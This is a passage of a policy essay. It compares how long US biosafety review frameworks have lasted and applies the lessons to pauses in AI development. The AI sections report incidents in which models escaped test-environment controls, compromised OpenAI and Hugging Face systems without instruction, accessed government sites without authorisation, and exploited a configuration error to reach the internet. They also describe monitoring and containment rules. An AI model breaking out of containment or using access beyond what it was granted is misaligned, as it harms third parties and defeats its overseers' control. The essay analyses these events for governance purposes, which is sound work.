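|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | June 1976 | In force, replacement in draft | 50 years | Condition of NIH funding |
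| Cambridge ordinance | February 1977 | In force | Almost 50 years | City law |
| Select Agent Program | 1996 | In force | 30 years | Federal statute |
| DURC policies | March 2012 | Replaced July 2026 | 14 years | Policy on federally funded research |
| H5N1 framework | February 2013 | Replaced December 2017 | Almost 5 years | Health department guidance |
| P3CO framework | December 2017 | Replaced July 2026 | 8½ years | Health department guidance |
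| DURC/PEPP policy | May 2024 | Replaced July 2026 | Overtaken as it took effect | Policy required by statute |
| DGOF policy | July 2026 | Agencies are still putting it into practice | Under 5 months | Policy required by statute |

How long a review framework lasts might depend on whether it rests on guidance or law, how easily officials can change what it covers, whether the people under review support it, and how much political attention it has drawn since COVID-19.

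### How NIH loosened the Guidelines

NIH (1976) applied the Guidelines to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and expected other laboratories in the United States and abroad to adopt them. The first version was strict because nobody had measured the hazards. Berg's committee had worried mainly about *E. coli*, whose risks turned out to be fairly easy to test. Most laboratories used the K-12 strain, which had lived in culture for decades and survived poorly in the human gut. In 1977 infectious-disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists later found that laboratory bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA did not infect mice. Critics reasonably objected that this test was narrow, but it was relevant to the strain whose rules NIH relaxed first.

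Relaxing the rules still took a long political fight. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, recalls a telegram that reached the health secretary's office in December 1978, supposedly from the Vatican, announcing "Habemus regimen recombinatum". The revision lowered containment for many experiments, exempted some of the safest and let local committees approve more of the work. It also broadened the national committee, to which NIH added 14 members that month, including six who were not biologists, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

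The 1978 revision also gave NIH a regular procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose a change. The national committee (the RAC) discussed each proposal and any public comments in an open session, and the NIH director then decided. For the next few years NIH changed the rules about every three months. In January 1980 it lowered physical containment requirements for some experiments with K-12, the strain then used in about 80 per cent of all studies. NIH then had to decide whether to exempt such experiments entirely, a question Fredrickson also took up in *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*. By the early 1980s NIH had exempted most of them.

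In 1981 two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the Guidelines voluntary. The next year the RAC decided to keep them mandatory but simplify them. Some supporters of mandatory rules feared that towns and states would write their own if NIH withdrew.

### The national committee runs out of work

As local committees took over the laboratory work, the RAC spent more of its time on gene therapy trials, which it reviewed in public. The FDA also had to approve these trials. In July 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the RAC and leaving approval to the FDA. After public comment, NIH (1996) chose instead to keep the RAC but cut it from 25 members to 15 and end its role in approving individual trials. The RAC would still discuss new issues in public. It recommended these changes at three meetings before NIH adopted them in October 1997.

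In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH checked trials that used the same type of virus to deliver genes and found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. The NIH Guidelines had required those reports all along, but nobody had noticed that the 23-year-old framework was barely working for this kind of research.

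When NIH ended the RAC's remaining reviews in 2019, it also stopped requiring researchers to submit their trials to the agency. It argued that the FDA and local committees already oversaw this research, and that other clinical research did not have to be reported twice. The RAC lost its powers one by one over about 40 years, but the rules it had helped to write stayed in force.

### What the August 2026 draft would replace

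The draft biosafety policy would end the Guidelines under that name. It would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the Guidelines should remain in force until at least the spring of 2027. The draft would extend coverage to natural pathogens. It would also cover all of an institution's laboratory research with biohazards if the institution received an NIH grant for any purpose. At present, only NIH support for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research triggers institution-wide coverage.

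Other changes reduce what institutions must do. The draft would no longer cover genetically modified plants, some of which currently need local approval. Biosafety committees now approve every trial that puts recombinant material into people. According to NIH, they would review only trials that meet certain conditions, such as using a product that can replicate or that patients can shed.

The rules on accidents would change most. Institutions would no longer have to tell NIH about some minor incidents, such as an animal bite in a low-containment laboratory that needed only basic first aid. But they would have to post every incident report, including minor ones, on a public website, so outsiders would no longer need to request them. According to *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary by the CITI Program, a research-training organisation, a proposed centre would analyse the incident data.

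The draft keeps the main parts of the 1976 design: compliance as a condition of funding, containment matched to risk, and review by a local committee. If NIH adopts it, the Guidelines, unlike the pathogen policies, will have lasted half a century and then been replaced by a successor that NIH itself wrote after six regional listening sessions and a comment period.

### Guidance and law

In Senate testimony, Parker (2024) traced those policies to a 2004 National Academies report on biotechnology and terrorism. Officials wrote all of them and could therefore withdraw them. P3CO was especially vulnerable because only the health department had a stake in keeping it.

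Legislatures enacted two of the frameworks in the table, the Cambridge ordinance and the Select Agent Program, and both are still in force, as is Britain's embryo law. Officials wrote the other six and have replaced four. This suggests that frameworks set in law last longer, but the numbers are tiny, and legislatures tend to act on subjects where people already broadly agree. The NIH Guidelines are also a large exception. Congress passed none of the bills introduced in the late 1970s to extend them to private industry, yet they lasted as a condition of NIH funding that an NIH director could have dropped at any time.

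The 2024 policy is an exception because Congress ordered it. The U.S. Code's *Federally-funded research with enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential* gave OSTP one year from 29 December 2022 to produce a policy. OSTP was more than four months late, and the statute set no penalty for missing the deadline. The statute also requires a review of the policy at least every four years.

The 2022 law requires the United States to have a policy, but it does not protect any particular one. On his first day in office, President Trump told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect, as the Congressional Research Service noted in March 2025. Following his order in May, the U.S. Government cited the law as part of its authority for replacing the policy that OSTP had written under it.

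Regular review should prevent neglect like that of P3CO, whose definition nobody amended after the NSABB recommended widening it in 2023. But a four-year cycle matches the presidential term, so each administration gets a lawful opportunity to rewrite the rules. The July 2026 policy is due for review by July 2030, eighteen months into the next presidency.

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would go much further than the 2022 statute. It would create an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, with nine members: five scientists, two national security experts, a biosafety expert and an executive director. Members could not have worked for the federal government in the previous three years. Federal agencies would need the board's approval to fund high-risk research, whereas the 2026 panel makes recommendations.

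The bill would also put review into law while keeping its scope easy to revise. It covers pathogens by name and by their capacity to spread and cause disease, and a majority of the board could add a pathogen or a category of research by publishing a notice. The president could remove board members only for specified causes. That protection may be weaker than it looks, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of comparable boards while their lawsuits continued. The bill would not cover research done without federal money.

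Congress has not come close to enacting the Risky Research Review Act. A Senate committee approved an earlier version 8 to 1 in September 2024, according to *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*, a report from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), but that version lapsed. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the present bill in March 2025. The committee approved it 11 to 2 that July, according to the AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*, and the Senate put it on the calendar on 17 September 2025. In August 2026, the legislation-tracking website Modern Action still listed it as waiting for floor action, and the House version had not left committee.

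The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Paul will then lose the committee chair because Democrats won the Senate in November, and Peters is retiring. A new sponsor could reintroduce the bill, and two lopsided committee votes suggest it has support in both parties, but it would have to start the legislative process again.

### Cambridge

The Cambridge ordinance grew out of the city's 1976 moratorium and its board of residents, none of whom was a molecular biologist. It has applied to private companies as well as universities from the start. The council revised it in 1981 as biotechnology firms began to arrive, and several neighbouring towns passed similar rules.

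The permit system survives, and the city's public health department runs it. A university or company needs a permit to work with recombinant DNA, and its laboratory must follow the NIH Guidelines and have a biosafety committee that includes community members. The residents' board was temporary, and regulating the research that people argued about publicly in 1976 has long been an administrative routine.

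Cambridge has both advantages that the federal pathogen policies lacked. Only the council can repeal the ordinance, and the city takes its technical standard from NIH, so councillors have not had to write their own containment rules. But if NIH replaces the Guidelines, Cambridge will have to decide whether its law follows the new policy, including the parts that drop coverage of plants and some clinical trials.

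Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so permits evidently did not drive companies away. Companies may even prefer a settled local rule to the risk of another moratorium. But Harvard and MIT would have drawn firms there with or without an ordinance, and the industry's growth does not show whether its research was safe.

### Changing the rules a piece at a time

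NIH could relax the rules for one strain of bacteria without reopening debate on the rest of the Guidelines. Officials rarely amended the pathogen policies this way. The health department extended its H5N1 framework to H7N9 in 2013, but the DURC list still had 15 agents when a new policy replaced it. When critics found fault with P3CO, the proposed remedy was a new policy, and each new policy let opponents argue about everything at once.

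Agencies could make small fixes. GAO made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over about a decade, and officials had carried out all but nine by December 2025. The P3CO recommendations were among those not carried out.

Part of the difference lies in the science. Researchers could test whether K-12 was dangerous without creating the danger they feared. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an enhanced influenza virus, so the debate over its risks remains unresolved. When GAO interviewed eight experts on gain-of-function research of concern, four thought it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses and four did not. The literature GAO reviewed identified no outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research, but one expert thought it had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". Officials who wanted to relax or tighten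 P3CO in stages would have had little new evidence to justify each stage.

The ability to revise the Guidelines is probably the strongest of the four explanations for why they lasted, but it depended on having a question that experiments could answer. Frequent amendments would have helped P3CO close its gaps, but they would not have settled whether the research was worth doing.

### The people under review

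Scientists helped write the Guidelines and sat on the RAC, and most came to accept local review as normal. Biosafety professionals still support local review. In March 2026 their association, ABSA International (2026), told NIH that it fully supported stronger local committees and asked NIH to distinguish clearly between its own requirements and local oversight.

The 2024 policy had support but did not last. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), which had long wanted tighter control of enhanced pathogens, called it a "strong step" after more than two years of consultation. Biosafety officers backed its aims, though many did not know how to apply it. This support could help only officials who wanted to keep the policy, and they had left by May 2025.

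Acceptance by researchers may also be a bad sign. P3CO lasted eight and a half years with little resistance from virologists, but very few of them ever had to deal with it. The July 2026 policy will test whether a framework can last without that acceptance, because the American Society for Microbiology opposes its categories and even some supporters of strict rules dislike its wording. If it survives a change of administration, researchers' consent will look much less important to a framework's survival.

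### Political attention after COVID-19

The pandemic turned a specialist argument into a national one. On 29 July 2026, nine days after OSTP approved the new policy, Anthony Fauci declined to answer dozens of questions at a Senate hearing and repeatedly invoked his right against self-incrimination, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). Without that national argument, a president probably would not have cancelled a research-review policy by executive order a day before it took effect.

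Officials were replacing pathogen policies before COVID-19. The H5N1 framework lasted less than five years, and P3CO replaced it in 2017. Recombinant DNA research was also a national controversy in 1976 and 1977, with hearings in Congress and a moratorium in Cambridge, but the Guidelines survived. The public lost interest as experiments gave reassuring results and no accident followed. COVID-19 increased public interest in pathogen research, because millions had died and nobody could rule out a laboratory origin.

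Political attention therefore explains the timing and abruptness of the 2025 break better than it explains the whole succession of frameworks. It also led to the 2022 statute and GAO's audits, which are better results than the hearings suggest. *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) introduces an essay by Nishant Sirohi, who calls the scrutiny of Fauci politically motivated and asks whether holding one scientist accountable can make research safer. Sirohi objects that oversight remains national and fragmented while the research crosses borders, which would be true whichever American policy had survived.

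### Long life and weak demands

A sceptic could explain the table more simply by arguing that frameworks last when they require little. NIH relaxed the rules for the most common experiments within four years and exempted most of them soon afterwards. Its penalties for the early breaches were mild, and for years researchers ignored a reporting duty without NIH noticing. Four projects were referred under P3CO in over seven years. On this view, nobody abolished these frameworks because they hindered nobody, and the 2026 policy may be short-lived because its requirements are substantial.

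The sceptic is largely right about P3CO, but the case against the NIH Guidelines is weaker. They were demanding at first, and NIH relaxed them publicly, after tests, and explained why. They can still stop work, because a local committee can withhold approval and a university that ignores it risks losing NIH money. But a clean safety record is not enough to show that the rules worked, since recombinant DNA experiments may have been harmless anyway. If so, NIH was right to relax the rules, and the remaining paperwork has not made anyone safer.

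A clean record also means little unless we know how many experiments it covers. Suppose the two influenza projects that passed P3CO review both finished without an accident. By the usual 95 per cent standard, that result would be compatible with an accident rate as high as 78 per cent per project, because at that rate two projects would both escape about one time in twenty. If 100,000 experiments finished without an accident, the same calculation would put the rate below about 0.003 per cent per experiment. Both figures assume that people noticed and reported any accidents, which the gene therapy trials show can't be taken for granted.

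Better evidence would start with what reviewers changed. If biosafety committees often raise containment, redesign experiments or reject them, and can explain why, then review is affecting the research. If they approve nearly everything as submitted, either applicants have learned to prepare good proposals or the committees are approving proposals without real scrutiny. Researchers should be able to begin counting these changes from the minutes that NIH has expected institutions to post since June 2025, though the minutes will omit problems that a biosafety officer fixes before the meeting.

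NIH could find out whether applicants are careful or committees are lax by sending many committees the same invented proposals, some with a serious flaw, and comparing their answers. Committees that missed the flaw or disagreed widely about the same experiment would have lasted without doing their job. The test would cost little and put nobody at risk.

Accident rates would be the most direct evidence. The draft policy's public reports could supply the number of accidents, but institutions would also have to publish how much work they do at each containment level. Otherwise, a careful university that reports every spill will look worse than a careless one that reports none. With both figures, NIH could check whether the accident rate rose after it relaxed a rule, and restore the rule if it did. NIH could also compare laboratories in Cambridge with similar private laboratories in towns that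 have no ordinance, if the private laboratories agreed to share their records.

A framework that delays hundreds of harmless tuberculosis experiments to catch one dangerous project may be worse than a laxer one, depending on how dangerous the project is. To judge this, agencies would need to record how long each review took and which experiments applicants abandoned.

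## What the comparison shows about pauses in AI development

Campaigners for a pause in AI development have cited the biology moratoria as precedents since 2023, and in 2026 two leading AI companies paused parts of their own work, mostly training. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good answers and completed tasks. Both stages run on thousands of specialised chips, and private companies pay for nearly all of the training.

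### The 2023 letter and its precedents

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It appeared on 22 March and has more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

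The institute argued that society had already "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, and its footnote gives the examples of "human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research, and eugenics".

These are weak precedents for the pause the signatories wanted. The 2014 gain-of-function pause applied only to research funded by one government, and it ended five years before the letter appeared. Germline editing has never had a shared moratorium, only separate national laws and repeated appeals. Many countries prohibit cloning to produce a child, but no large industry was waiting to do it. Eugenics was a set of government policies that people came to reject, so we can learn little from it about how to halt research. None of the four examples involved all the key developers of a profitable technology stopping together.

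The 2023 letter's footnote omits the closest precedent, the recombinant DNA pause of 1974, which lasted seven months and ended with shared rules. The institute knew of it, since the letter cites the Asilomar AI Principles, which grew out of a 2017 meeting at the same conference centre. The scientists who met there in 1975 set themselves an easier task, letting most experiments resume once containment matched a rough estimate of the risk. The 2023 signatories wanted rules that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that nobody could have met for recombinant DNA in 1975.

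The scope of the proposed pause was also unclear. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it meant models "larger than GPT-4", not all AI research. Larger models are not always more powerful, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so a rival laboratory could not have known where the limit was.

No major developer paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. In 2025 the institute published a stronger statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It now has more than 134,000 signatures. The 2015 summit set almost the same conditions for germline editing, and neither statement named anyone to decide when they had been met.

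According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the 2025 statement lacked details on how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The germline record gives each side some support. The early appeals led to a detailed plan, but nobody has carried it out. Berg's committee, which included such details in its first letter, made much more progress.

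### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them in a test environment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how they compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

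OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work to decide what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

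OpenAI gave priority to workloads for safety and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended), much as NIH made exceptions to its 2014 pause that let the MERS mouse studies resume early. Both choices make sense, because stopping the work most likely to reduce a danger is a poor way to manage it. But OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the priorities and assessed its own requests.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Early news reports linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI gave a more specific cause in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards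 after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

OpenAI's exit condition was as loose as the one influenza researchers set in 2012. The company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). It investigated the incident, fixed the gap and resumed after 11 days. That may have been long enough to repair a configuration error, but no outside body had to confirm it. The 2012 pause at least included the leading laboratories in its field, whereas OpenAI's rivals could continue training.

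### The rules that followed

OpenAI published its standing rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Under these rules, a model goes through three stages, which are research, use by employees and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

- **Research:** Models train without live internet access, and teams of models continually try to break out of the isolated environments. Monitors track all activity by frontier research models. The company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job.
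- **Use by employees:** The company first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The model can then have access to the internet and company systems.
- **Public release:** The company runs more safety tests and examines alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

The rules also include safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

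This arrangement resembles the NIH Guidelines more than P3CO. Reviewers ask whether containment is good enough at each stage, and rarely whether the model is worth building. OpenAI's isolated computers parallel Asilomar's physical containment, and its alignment training, which should make a model less likely to misuse its access, parallels Asilomar's biological containment.

The parallel is weaker when it comes to showing that safeguards work. Experiments on *E. coli* K-12 justified looser rules for years because laboratories kept using much the same strain. AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a successful containment test on one model is only modest evidence about its successor. OpenAI will have to keep repeating its tests, and may have less reason to relax its rules than NIH had.

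OpenAI's reviewers can delay a product. In late September the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but, according to the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar". The authority to refuse a release is still internal. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company began revising in August 2026, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to EconoTimes, the advisory group also settles disagreements over whether to disclose a safety incident.

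### Who outside could check

Universities had to answer to NIH, and NIH eventually had to answer to auditors and Congress. AI companies have begun inviting in outside assessors, mostly on terms the companies set. On 16 November, after both of its pauses, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations that study AI systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for on-site access, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

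An assessment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggests how much the publication terms matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence.

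That is more than the health department disclosed about its P3CO reviews, but a reader still has to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic plans to go further in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* by giving evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could check whether a pause was real, particularly if they could report a breach without the company's consent.

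Governments may also force disclosure. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards. A court could impose conditions that the company cannot revise on its own, but a lawsuit usually follows an accident and does little to prevent the first one.

### Compute thresholds and capability tests

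Legislators have often defined the most powerful AI models by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its scope from these two laws.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that the 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*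 (IT之家, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes its training is more efficient.

A compute threshold has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a list of pathogens. Developers know how many operations they used, just as virologists know which virus they are working with, so both rules are easy to apply. But both miss dangers from unexpected sources. The 2013 framework did not cover H7N9, and a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover many of the best models of 2026.

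Compute thresholds also go out of date faster, because better methods reduce the computing needed for the same capability. If that amount shrank to a third each year, it would shrink ninefold in two years, so a tenfold cut in the threshold would preserve its reach for about that long. If it shrank to a sixth each year, the cut would last about 15 months. A legislature that revised its threshold every four years, the cycle for the US pathogen policy, would fall behind in either case.

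Capability tests are closer to the definitions that describe a finished pathogen. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August the company decided that its Astra model might have reached that level and added monitoring. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Acting on the possibility was sensible because the model already existed and could have done damage while the tests continued.

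A test may understate what a model can do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows that an agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold partly by testing with little computing power. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also becoming harder as models improve. A regulator would need to specify the test conditions as well as the passing score.

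Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers could use an earlier measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. He proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

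Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Test set-ups vary and the companies measure loss on different text, so comparisons between companies are rough.

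Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks. During the 2014 pause, some researchers also turned to permitted work, but that work was safer because it used no live virus. Anyone writing a limit should therefore ask what developers will do instead.

| What the rule measures | Example in biology | Example in AI | Main weakness |
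|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into the work | The 15 agents in the 2012 DURC policy | Operations used in training | Misses danger from other inputs |
| A warning sign during the work | The growth limit on EcoHealth's viruses | Pretraining loss | May not track the danger, and someone has to report it |
| The finished product | A highly transmissible and virulent pathogen | Critical cybersecurity capability | Depends on forecasts or on tests that can understate it |

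The growth limit did little good in the EcoHealth case because a key report reached NIAID so late. For a loss limit to work, somebody outside the company would need to receive the figures during training. Anthropic's proposal combines independent evaluators inside the laboratories with several measures, including final capabilities, a model's ability to evade monitoring and AI's share of the development work.

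### Private money and close rivals

The US government could pause virus research because it paid for most of the disputed experiments. It has no comparable grants to withhold from the leading AI companies, so a funding pause would not affect the most important training runs. A compulsory AI pause would need a law that applies regardless of who funds the work, like the rules on dangerous pathogens or Britain's licensing of fertility clinics. OpenAI wants governments to support agreements among laboratories by changing incentives and helping with monitoring, though its support for that principle will be easier to judge when there is a bill that would cost it money.

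A pause in AI development should be easier to negotiate than a moratorium covering every molecular biology laboratory or fertility clinic, because there are few leading developers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the safety policies that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and fewer companies than that can train the strongest models.

But those firms compete much more directly than Berg's colleagues did. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the leading companies were signing a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The next month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, although agreement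 looked difficult, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that no incident prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

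The delay shows that a company will accept some loss on its own. It is poor evidence that a company would stop for six months, or that its rivals would wait. Competition strained compliance even in academic biology, where the UCSF team that broke the NIH Guidelines in 1977 was racing to clone a single gene. A common pause removes the fear of falling behind, as the 1974 moratorium largely did, but only if each company believes that the others have stopped. An AI agreement would need better verification than Berg's committee had, and would eventually have to include Chinese developers.

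### Data centres and the laboratory bench

An AI pause should be easier to verify than a virology pause in one respect, because large training runs need large buildings. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs almost 13,000 chips for 90 days. Inspectors could find a data centre of that size through its electricity use, chip purchases or satellite images. A researcher altering a virus works in a room that looks like any other high-containment laboratory.

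The advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 1,300 of the same chips, few enough to fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. The reply is fair, but it supports monitoring only for the very largest runs.

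Observers outside a data centre also cannot easily see what the chips are doing. The same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and OpenAI's pauses stopped only some of this work. Inspectors would need company records or monitoring equipment on the chips to tell which work was under way. Similarly, a visitor to an H5N1 laboratory during the 2012 pause could not easily have seen which experiments were being done.

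### AI in the 2026 biology policy

AI and the life sciences overlap in the US policy of July 2026 on dangerous pathogen research, which does not restrict computational work until someone proposes to make the designed agent.

The U.S. Government makes one exception, for computational work that involves an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a listed foreign country. This exception depends on who does the work, not on how dangerous the design is. The government could fund an American team to design a pathogen on a computer, yet refuse to fund harmless modelling because of where a collaborator works.

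There is a reasonable case for leaving most computational research alone, because scientists use the same tools to design vaccines and treatments, and the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, includes biotechnology among its priorities. But a finished design could itself enable harm, and the serious consequences the policy is meant to prevent include such information hazards.

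The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens, Nextgov reports. But the policy does not give the group of agencies that will monitor AI and biology the power to stop a project. It also does not require the independent review panel to include an AI expert, although the panel may add one.

AI companies apply their own rules to their models. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability, and its framework requires safeguards before it releases a model at that level. Altman and Amodei also signed the June 2026 letter that called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, warning that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" to biological weapons. Screening could catch some dangerous designs when a customer ordered the DNA, regardless of who funded the computer work. A company's safeguards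 act earlier, when somebody asks a model for help, but they do not bind other developers.
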